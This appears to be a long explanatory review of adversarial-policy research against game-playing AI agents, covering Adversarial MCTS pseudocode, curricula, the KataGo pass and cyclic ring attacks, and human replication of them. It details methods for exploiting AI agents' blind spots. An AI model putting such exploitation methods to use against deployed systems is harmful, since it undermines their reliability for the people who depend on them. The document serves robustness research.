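Suppose the adversary can choose between a solid move, which gives it a 40% chance of winning, and a trap. If the victim answers the trap correctly, the adversary's chance is 5%, and otherwise it is 95%. An ordinary search that finds the correct answer will value the trap at close to 5% and choose the solid move. But if the victim's policy gives the correct answer a probability of only 10%, Adversarial MCTS values the trap at

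$$0.1\times 5\%+0.9\times 95\%=86\%$$

and sets it. Against a player who sees through the trap, this is a bad move, which helps to explain how an adversary can beat a superhuman program and lose to a beginner.

Adversarial MCTS also excludes positions where it is the victim's turn from its visit counts and average evaluations, unless the game has ended there. The adversary's network is trained only on positions from its own turns, so its evaluations of other positions would probably be unreliable.

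Wang and colleagues describe four ways of predicting the victim's replies:

| Variant | Source of the predicted reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample (A-MCTS-S) | The victim's policy head | One run of the victim's network per prediction |
| Sample, more accurate (A-MCTS-S++) | The policy head, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to eight runs per prediction |
| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | A complete new search with the victim's network | Multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits |
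| Victim model (A-MCTS-VM) | A copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict its moves against the adversary | Similar to A-MCTS-S in play, plus extra training; requires the weights |

The sampling variant perfectly predicts the probabilities of a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does. Averaging over rotations and reflections matches KataGo's default behaviour more closely but didn't improve play. The recursive variant can model a searching victim almost exactly, apart from randomness in the search, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need around 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. The victim model is an idea for getting similar accuracy with less computation. An attacker could train this model from scratch without the victim's weights, though Wang and colleagues expect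 that to require even more than the tens of millions of time steps that other researchers needed for simpler games.

The benefit of modeling the victim accurately seems to depend on which victims the adversary trained against. Wang and colleagues' first adversary trained only against victims without search. Against a victim with 8 visits, it won 15% of games with the sampling variant and 88% with the recursive one. Both variants used the same network, so the higher win rate came from better predictions of the victim's moves. Their later adversary, which had also trained against searching victims, did no better with the recursive variant in tests with up to 128 victim visits. Its value head had learned from the results of games against such victims, which may have made up for the sampling variant's cruder predictions.

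### From a random network to a strong victim

The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying the victim's weights would break the rules of grey-box access, and Wang and colleagues also wanted the adversary to explore instead of becoming a slightly better version of KataGo. One of their side experiments suggests that the starting point affects what an adversary finds. They started an adversary from an early KataGo network and trained it against a KataGo they had modified to restrict passing. The adversary learned to exploit the modification but lost to unmodified KataGo.

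The adversary's network is also smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and a single evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

A random network loses nearly every game, but it can still learn from those games because KataGo's design trains extra outputs to predict more than the result. They predict things such as which player will own each point of the board at the end and what the opponent's next move will be. The program doesn't use these predictions to choose moves.

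The other remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary can begin against an early, weak one and move on to stronger ones. The first adversary's curriculum had six networks, all playing without search, the earliest from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The adversary advanced to the next network each time it won more than half its games.

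The later adversary had a much longer curriculum of 28 stages. It started from a far weaker network and worked through 11 networks without search. After that, the victim was always the latest network, and its number of visits roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. Wang and colleagues raised the threshold for advancing from 50% to 75% once the victim began to search.

The whole procedure looks like this, with the sampling variant of the search:

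```
adversary = network with random weights
stages = [(early network, no search), ..., (latest network, no search),
          (latest network, 2 visits), ..., (latest network, 131,072 visits)]

for each (victim, visits) in stages:
    repeat until the adversary's win rate passes the threshold
    (in the last stage, until training ends):

        play games of adversary against victim:
            on the adversary's turn:
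                run ADVERSARIAL_SEARCH and play a move
                store the position and the search's move probabilities
            on the victim's turn:
                let the victim search with its own visits and play
                store nothing

        label each stored position with the result of its game
        train the adversary's network on the stored positions:
            policy head: predict the search's move probabilities
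            value head:  predict the result of the game
            extra heads: predict ownership of points, next moves, etc.

ADVERSARIAL_SEARCH(position):
    repeat until the tree holds 600 counted visits:
        start at the current position
        while the position is in the tree and the game is not over:
            adversary to move: follow the move with the best
                               value + exploration bonus
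            victim to move:    draw a move from the victim's policy head
        add the new position to the tree and update the averages
    return move probabilities in proportion to visits
```

The recursive variant differs only in how the search picks the victim's move: it runs the victim's complete search instead of sampling from the victim's policy head.

The adversary's attack changes as the curriculum moves from weak victims to strong ones. Attacks that worked on the weakest network early in training did not transfer well to later networks, and the finished adversary did poorly against the weakest network. Wang and colleagues conclude that each version of the victim has its own weaknesses. The early stages may help mainly by teaching the adversary enough Go to win some games.

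Wang and colleagues measure computing in days of work for one V100, a type of graphics processor. Training the first adversary took 20 V100 days and about 92,000 games. Training the later one took 2,223 V100 days, or about six years on a single processor, and about a million games. KataGo itself took at least 15,881 V100 days. The later adversary therefore used at most 14% of KataGo's computing but less than 2% of its games, because each game takes a lot of computing when the victim uses 100,000 visits per move. Not all of this computing was necessary, since the adversary was already winning 94% of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits after just over half of it.

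### A best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method, ISMCTS-BR, at about the same time to estimate exploitability in many games. It too freezes the victim, trains a network by tree search and uses the victim's policy to predict its replies during the search.

The method of Timbers and colleagues also handles games with hidden information, such as poker, where the search has to estimate how likely each hand is from what the victim has done. Suppose the victim is equally likely to hold an ace or a king, always bets with an ace and bets half the time with a king. After a bet, the probability of an ace is $1/(1+\tfrac12)=\tfrac23$. To calculate this, the attacker needs the victim's action probabilities for every hand it might have held, not just its moves with the hand it held. If the victim only returns single actions, Timbers and colleagues suggest querying it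 repeatedly or training a second network to imitate it.

In games small enough to calculate the best response exactly, researchers could check how close the learned response came to it. Against a policy that played at random, the learned response achieved at least 95% of the maximum in most games. Against partly trained policies in seven small games, it achieved between 94.9% and 99.9%.

Results for Slumbot, a strong poker program, show that such an estimate can be far too low. The learned response won 1.259 big blinds per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. An older method, which used a shallow search and a hand-written rule for valuing positions, had won 0.522 and 0.763 with different sets of bets. But it won 4.020 when researchers restricted it to checking and calling in the first two rounds of betting. Timbers and colleagues used a reproduction of Slumbot, so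 the figures may not be exactly comparable, but the learned response probably found less than a third of what an opponent could win.

For Go, the victims were two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. One had learned to evaluate positions from the final results of games, and the other from its own evaluations 25 moves later. The first won only 23% of games between the two, but it was less exploitable as measured by the learned response's win rate. The learned response won about 20% of its games against the first version and about 40% against the second, with both using 800 visits.

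The earlier figures of 20% and 40% were lower bounds, and training with a curriculum raised them a great deal. Timbers and colleagues trained the adversary first against AlphaZero with 1 visit, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They put the result at around 90%. Wang and colleagues, reading the same training curves, give 90% for AlphaZero without search and 65% for AlphaZero with 800 visits. The earlier figures therefore probably reflected the difficulty of training an adversary more than the strength of the victims.

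The two attacks on Go differ mainly in their victims. Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero, while Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was somewhere between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman, and that KataGo was stronger than any human at the settings they attacked. Timbers and colleagues' curriculum varied only the amount of search, not the network. They used roughly 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to generate games and 4 older chips to train the network, far more hardware than Gleave and colleagues needed for their robots.

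### Searching over starting positions and rewards

An attacker can also look for a victim's weaknesses without training an opponent. Samvelyan used a method called MADRID to search for situations that a football agent plays badly. It needs no access to the victim's internal workings and no gradients, the calculations that show how to adjust a network's weights. Samvelyan presents it as faster and more general than the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero, which rely on tree search that takes a lot of computation.

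MADRID needs a simulator that can start the game from any position and a reference policy for comparison. The attack on the robots needed neither of these, nor tree search. MADRID produces a list of positions rather than an opponent that can bring them about. A developer looking for gaps in training might prefer the list, but it doesn't give a lower bound on exploitability.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the trained opponent but change what it is rewarded for. A reward that arrives only at the end of a sumo match doesn't tell an adversary which of its many movements helped. Jiang and colleagues use large language models, which can generate both text and program code, to write more detailed rewards. Their method, ARCS, proceeds as follows:

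1. One language model receives a description of the game and writes several reward functions.
2. A separate adversary trains briefly with each of them.
3. A second language model compares the training records and picks the most effective reward.
4. The first model receives the winning reward and its record, and writes a new set.

After several rounds, an adversary trains fully with the best reward. In the sumo contest, for example, the rewards included bonuses for destabilising the opponent and penalties for tilting over.

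ARCS then concentrates on critical states, where a mistake by the victim does the most damage. To find them, it trains an auxiliary policy that chooses a limited number of moments at which to replace the victim's action with a random one, so as to lower the victim's score as much as possible. During a final stage of training, the adversary receives the extra reward

$$(-\Delta O+\Delta A)(1-m)$$

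Here $\Delta O$ measures how much the adversary's action changes what the victim observes next, $\Delta A$ measures how much it changes the victim's next action, and $m$ is 0 in critical states and 1 elsewhere. The adversary is rewarded most for making small changes to what the victim sees that cause large changes in what the victim does in critical states. The blocker that made a runner fall without touching it had learned something similar without this explicit incentive.

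Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods across several environments. They describe the attack as black-box because it doesn't use the victim's weights or gradients, but the attacker sees the victim's observations as well as its own. Finding critical states seems to require a practice version of the game in which the attacker can override the victim's actions. The amount of computation grows with the number of candidate rewards, because each one needs its own training run in every round.

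### Partners and third parties

All these adversaries play against the victim. The same training does not work in a cooperative game, where both players share a score. An adversary rewarded for lowering the victim's score can refuse to help, which makes every victim look equally weak.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-sabotage" for an adversary hurting its own score in order to hurt the other player's. For example, in one simple game, two players each choose left or right and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the second player also has a third option that costs both players a point whatever the first player does, an adversary will always take it. The first player can't prevent this and learns nothing from it. Without that option, the adversary would punish a first player who always went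 left by going right. The first player could then learn to mix left and right equally, which guarantees an average score of 0.5.

Lauffer and colleagues rule out sabotage by requiring the adversary to be rational, which they define as playing a policy $\pi$ that is a best response to at least one possible partner policy $\pi'$. In notation, $\pi\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')$, where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. This requirement changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the victim most is also the best response to the victim.

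A learning algorithm can't easily enforce this condition directly. Rational policy gradient, their training method, instead gives the adversary a practice partner called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well with the manipulator. The manipulator trains to make the adversary learn habits that work badly with the victim. In simplified form, with $\theta$ for the adversary's weights and $\mu$ for the manipulator's, each round computes

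$$\theta'=\theta+\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\mu),\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\nabla_\mu U_{\text{victim}}(\theta')$$

The first step predicts how the adversary will change after training with the manipulator to increase their shared score $U$. The second adjusts the manipulator so that the changed adversary will lower the victim's score, $U_{\text{victim}}$. The adversary then takes its real training step. The manipulator is not needed after training. The adversary also trains a small share of the time with the victim itself, so that it doesn't fail just because it has never played with it.

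Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. A victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned that the two players move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. This is a real weakness, since a well-meaning person could easily go anticlockwise too.

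A second test used a game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. An ordinary adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins. Rational policy gradient barely lowered the score of a victim trained by self-play, from 0.98 in training to 0.96, which made the victim look robust. But a variant that searched for partners with whom the victim did badly and another agent did well cut the score to 0.16.

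Taken literally, the rationality condition can allow sabotage. In one small Overcooked kitchen, a player can stop all deliveries by standing in front of the plate dispenser. The score is then zero whatever the other player does, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to that partner and meets the condition. The training method makes this loophole hard to use, because a manipulator that always blocks gives the adversary nothing to learn from and so can't steer it. The method requires playing games with the victim but doesn't need access to the victim's weights. The main extra computation is calculating how the manipulator affects the adversary's learning.

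In systems with several parties, an attack can come through a neutral agent, which is neither the victim's opponent nor its partner. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this kind of attack. Exploitability in a two-player game measures only what the opponent can win, so even an agent with zero exploitability might be vulnerable to a third party.

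## How the attacks on Go programs work

Wang and colleagues' training method produced two different ways of beating KataGo. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. After the team blocked that, a second adversary learned to capture large rings of stones. Both attacks depend on a few more rules of Go.

### Capture, life and scoring

Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty.

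A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning that it can't be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but can't fill either one first because the stone placed there would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. It can sometimes survive by winning a race to capture some of the stones around it before its own liberties run out.

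A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, or play on if they disagree. Programs can't negotiate, so Wang and colleagues scored their games with a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go. These rules remove dead stones only from territory whose owner could pass for the rest of the game without losing the stones around it. Each player then scores the points their remaining stones occupy, plus any empty region that touches only their stones.

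A few stray stones can therefore change who wins. Suppose each player has 60 stones on the board. Forty of Black's stones surround a corner with 40 empty points inside, and the other 20 are scattered among White's stones on the rest of the board, where 201 points are empty. Human players would treat the scattered stones as dead and give White 281 points to Black's 80. But if White's area is not yet secure, and every empty region in it touches at least one black stone, neither player gets those 201 points under the computer rules. Black then wins by 100 points to 66.5, which includes the 6.5 points White received in these experiments for moving second.

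### The pass attack

The first adversary steered its games towards this kind of finish. It took one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, placed some weak stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo then passed too and lost. The adversary, using 600 visits, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. It predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although one more pass would make KataGo lose by 86. The adversary's value head estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly the true figure. Even a neural network much smaller than KataGo's can therefore learn to judge these positions.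 Wang and colleagues think KataGo hadn't learned to because its self-play games looked very different from these.

An older KataGo network, taken from about a quarter of the way through training and playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed after KataGo did if that would win the game. The newer network was harder to beat. The best simple program against it played random moves near the edge and won 45% of its games as White but almost none as Black.

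Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a 2022 discussion on the Online Go Server forum, players pointed out that KataGo would have won under human scoring. One wrote that the adversary had only beaten "the server, or the ruleset". Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained with this version of the rules at least as often as with any other, and that they had switched off the options that make it pass early for the benefit of human opponents. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, one of the team added that KataGo would have lost the sample games under every area-scoring rule set it had supported. Another commenter suggested that such positions might still have been too rare in training for KataGo to learn from them.

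KataGo lost under the rules it was set up to play, but in positions it had probably hardly practised. The weakness matters little in practice, because even a short search shows that a second pass loses the game, so KataGo chooses another move. The adversary won at most 8% of its games against KataGo with 16 visits and none with 32.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the weakness lasted for years because it didn't affect games against people. However, a former moderator in the *Potential rank inflation* discussion recalled an earlier, similar problem, in which a cheat provoked a bot into passing early and exploited this from several accounts.

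The team stopped the attack with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own completely secure territory. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play, by about 30 Elo points. Without search, the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and it won 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The rule also created a new weakness in a type of standoff called a seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so both players normally leave it alone and pass. In one position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the modified version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5.

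### The cyclic attack

The team then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule. Its early attacks followed no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to build a large group with few liberties. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and then lose both groups. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings.

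The diagram shows the end of such an attack, at a much smaller scale than in a real game. `V` is a victim's stone, `A` is an adversary's stone, and `*` is the ring's last liberty.

```
A A A A A A A
A V V V V V A
A V A A A V A
A V A . A V A
A V A A * V A
A V V V V V A
A A A A A A A
```

The adversary plays at `*` and captures all 16 stones of the ring. The adversary's stones inside the ring had no way out and only one eye, so they would normally be dead. But they fill most of the space inside the ring, and the victim can no longer capture them in time.

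Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a full game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board. The group had a shape called a square four, which normally can't make two eyes, so most players would have considered it dead. Elsewhere, the adversary played near the edge and let KataGo dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

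At move 74, the adversary began to use its apparently dead stones to encircle KataGo's. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left and led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group. At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

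The finished adversary won most of its games even when KataGo used far more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo has the passing rule | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
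| 4,096 | No | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | No | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | No | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The adversary did just as well when KataGo played without the passing rule, so it wasn't exploiting a side effect of that rule. It could have exploited one in positions with seki.

The adversary's result depended almost entirely on whether it captured the ring. When it failed, it had usually given up most of the board for nothing. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, eight sample wins at 4,096 visits have margins of 47.5 to 133.5 points, while two sample losses have margins of 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary built rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

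### Why more search doesn't save the ring

KataGo lost 36 of 50 games even with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer. The search uses the value head to evaluate the position at the end of each line it follows. If the value head still rates the ring as safe there, defending the ring looks like a wasted move. The search can detect the danger only if it follows a line to the capture, or close enough to it for the value head to evaluate the position correctly.

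The number of possible move sequences grows quickly as KataGo looks further ahead. If there are ten plausible moves at each turn, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three moves but 100 million sequences of eight. KataGo examines only some of them, and it chooses which ones using the same network that misjudges the ring of stones.

As the adversary trained against deeper searches, it learned to set traps that took more moves to play out. Wang and colleagues took 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits and 25 that it lost with 10 million, and counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves with 1,600 visits and 8.4 with 10 million. In six of the games with 1,600 visits the count was only three, while in every game with 10 million it was at least five.

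More search helps against a given trap. The team chose ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and let it search for longer. It found a correct move in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. These positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary set harder traps. In five positions from games it had won against KataGo with 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits, roughly 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments.

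These positions are better evidence about KataGo's judgement than the falling win rates. Some of the drop from 97% to 72% may come from the adversary making more mistakes, because it predicts KataGo's moves as though KataGo didn't search. The difference between 82% and 72% could also be chance, because there were only 50 games at each level.

KataGo's wins don't necessarily show that it recognised the danger either. Pelrine studied ten games that an adversary lost to KataGo playing with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish a game it was winning.

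Later versions of KataGo were trained on ring positions, but a retrained adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*).

### What the network gets wrong

For most of a game against the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before KataGo loses the ring. In one game on the *Adversarial policies in Go* website, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It then fell below 1% again, returned to 99% and fell once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's estimates usually change more slowly and are less confident.

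The researchers also changed KataGo's evaluation without changing who was winning. They took positions with a ring and broke the ring by moving one stone or swapping the colours of one or two. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, since the positions were otherwise nearly identical.

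Wang and colleagues then looked for the error inside the network. Each layer of KataGo's network produces 256 grids of numbers, each with one number per point on the board. Breaking a ring changed two or three of the grids in layer 26 across the whole board. Moving a stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect. The same grids differed between this version of KataGo and a later one that had trained on ring positions. These grids seem connected to the mistake, but they may not be its source, because the two versions begin to differ several layers earlier. The team also compared only a few positions.

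The error doesn't always make KataGo overconfident. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* pointed out that a network that hasn't learned a concept will mistake some safe groups for dead and some dead groups for safe. An adversary only needs to be able to cause one of these kinds of mistake reliably.

### Other programs and a novice

The adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs without further training. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, which the team estimates is already superhuman. Even a few wins are remarkable, because the best human players almost never beat these programs and a typical player of the adversary's general strength would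 have no realistic chance.

The low win rates don't show that these programs evaluate rings more accurately than KataGo. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it often predicted the wrong reply. Wu, KataGo's developer, tested positions by hand and found that Leela Zero and ELF badly misjudged rings too. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, he suggests the adversary did worse mainly because it had trained specifically against KataGo. Differences in playing style may also have made rings harder to set up. People playing the attack by hand have since beaten Leela Zero, and Gleave, McLean and colleagues report similar wins against the programs Sai and Fine Art.

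A program can also escape the attack without judging the position correctly. The finished adversary did poorly against the weakest KataGo network it had trained against, even though that network was never good at judging such positions. Pelrine's analysis of an earlier stage of training offers a likely reason. When that network was far ahead, it made many defensive moves whether or not it needed them, and some happened to save the group under attack. Human beginners often play this way too.

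That may have helped Tony Wang, the novice on the team, beat the adversary. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He also beat the earlier, pass-based adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

### Why rings confuse the network

The team didn't know about the problem with rings before training the adversary, but Wu did. In a forum thread, he recalled that the weakness was first discovered in about 2020 or 2021, and that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF and, he thought, MiniGo at the time. All of them made the same mistake. Nobody knew that an opponent could reliably produce such positions from the start of a game, so the error looked too rare to matter until the adversary found a way to cause it in nearly every game.

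Wu's explanation begins with the programs' convolutional networks, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours in each layer. Information about a distant stone therefore takes many layers to arrive. Wu thinks the network learns to count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty and receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Totals also pass in the other direction, so every stone can receive information about the whole group.

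This works if the group has ends. In a ring, the total eventually returns to where it started, and nothing marks the liberties it already includes, so the same liberties could be added again. A ring with three liberties could look as if it had six after the total has gone round twice and nine after three times, and would then seem to be in no danger.

The network could learn a better method, but training would do little to push it toward one. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so a simple count would work in the rest. A correct method would probably take up more of the network and be harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause the same trouble, because they are very common and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu says he is more than 70% confident that this explanation is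 broadly right, even if some details are wrong.

One objection in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* is that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replies that this supports his explanation, because the mistake appears only when a large ring is present. He compared positions in which a group forms a closed ring around enemy stones with positions in which the ring is left open. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings and had no trouble with the open ones, wherever the liberties were.

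In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, where Wu recalled his earlier tests, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what a network had learned without examining its internal workings. Wu agreed that his account was "not proven", but offered more evidence. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could edit a position and see which groups it predicted would survive. The big errors in these predictions appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring, but not when he made other changes.

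He had also trained smaller networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. In these networks, information about a group's eyes reached only part of the group, and the networks no longer treated the most distant stones as definitely alive. This supports the idea that information travels along a group step by step, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

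The details about liberties are the least certain. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo receives liberty counts as an extra input, which its developers added to reduce mistakes about large groups. The network may therefore be miscounting something related, such as eyes or the liberties a group could gain later.

The team later built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can exchange information between distant parts of the board in a single layer. It was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack, which is a bigger problem for Wu's account. *Adversarial policies in Go* concludes that convolutional networks can't be the root cause. Wu had said in advance that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. A transformer may learn a similar shortcut in a different way, since the shortcut would work almost as well in ordinary games.

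This objection doesn't rule out the shortage of large rings in self-play as a cause. Wu reports that KataGo's predictions for ring positions changed dramatically within two months after some were added to its training, which suggests that they had rarely appeared there before. But rarity doesn't explain why the network misjudges rings so badly when it copes with many other unusual positions. The error probably comes from what it learned from ordinary groups. A large, connected group with plenty of space around it is usually safe, and a network trained on few exceptions could easily judge a ring the same way.

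## When people win by unusual play

Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it to beat several top programs without computer help during play. He had no access to the programs' weights or network outputs, and he studied far fewer games than the adversary had played in training.

To win like this, a player needs to know of a mistake that the agent makes reliably, have a plan for bringing it about from the start of a game, and be skilful enough to carry the plan out. Repeated access to a frozen agent makes this easier, because the player can learn from each attempt. If a program always responds to the same moves in the same way, a person who has beaten it once can replay the game. In the comments on a 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of Wang's team says the ring attack was different.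 As far as the team knows, it was the first exploit that didn't repeat a specific sequence of moves and still consistently beat top Go programs that were using substantial search.

### Pelrine's games against Go programs

Pelrine is a strong amateur, not a professional. The LessWrong post puts him at about 6 dan, roughly the equivalent of an international master in chess. Wang and colleagues and the project's page *Human games* report these results:

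| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won at every handicap |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won; number of attempts not given |
| KataGo, tournament version | 100,000 visits | Won; number of attempts not given |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server at the time, and its operator had no connection with the research team. In the one even game that Pelrine lost to it, he still captured a ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

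The wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack can work against a deep search, but not how often. The 15 even games against JBXKata005 are better evidence that the method is reliable. His handicap wins can be compared with those of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

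Pelrine follows the same plan as the adversary, and he also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had built the inner group that the ring would surround by move 36. By move 95 he had lured KataGo into a position where its best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to protect the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when those stones could no longer escape.

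Against Leela Zero, he took a risk that would make little sense against a good human player. At move 95 he passed up a safe connection between his stones to try to surround the ring. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't detect the danger in time and resigned at move 199.

Pelrine's attack went even less smoothly in the game where the bot had nine handicap stones. The extra stones surrounded his inner group from the start, making it harder to set up. When he completed the outer ring at move 141, it had so many defects that the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones. The bot did neither and resigned at move 227.

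Other people have repeated the attack, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Pelrine's play. The team member who commented on LessWrong also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have beaten versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap.

### Attacks that are harder to copy

Pelrine also tried to copy the play of newer adversaries, which had trained against versions of KataGo that had practised ring positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes both his successes and his failures.

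One attack gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture, and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. Pelrine could set up the required shapes fairly easily, and he beat the December 2023 version of KataGo when it played without search. All his attempts failed when KataGo searched with 256 or 512 visits, although the adversary he was copying won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

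This is probably because the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what happens next. If there are valuable moves elsewhere on the board, KataGo will probably play one of those instead. If there are none, it will predict that the adversary continues locally, search that continuation and find the danger. An attacker has to keep the value of moves elsewhere between these extremes. The adversary can probably do this much more precisely than a person because it can query the victim's network.

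The ring attack leaves more room for error. It works better the less KataGo searches near the ring, and the player can hide the danger by making the capture take more moves. Even so, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts with one new version of the attack to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits. He kept losing even though he carefully copied the distinctive shapes, so he had probably missed some subtler part of the adversary's method. In the game he won, his decisive threat against the ring also served another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the ring.

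Another adversary made its rings larger and longer. Pelrine copied this strategy successfully on his third attempt, playing against the same KataGo network with 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the inner group big without letting KataGo invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. A person can follow the instruction "make the ring bigger" much more easily than they can reproduce an exact arrangement of stones.

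Pelrine found the team's vision transformer program the easiest of these targets, even though it used 65,536 visits. Two professionals had also played that program, in three games that the team paid for. One of them, Ryan Li, beat it by using a different weakness. He opened his first game with the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult sequence of moves in the corner. The program misplayed it, and Li held his lead to the end. He agreed to avoid the sequence in his second game and lost. The other, Yilun Yang, lost his only game.

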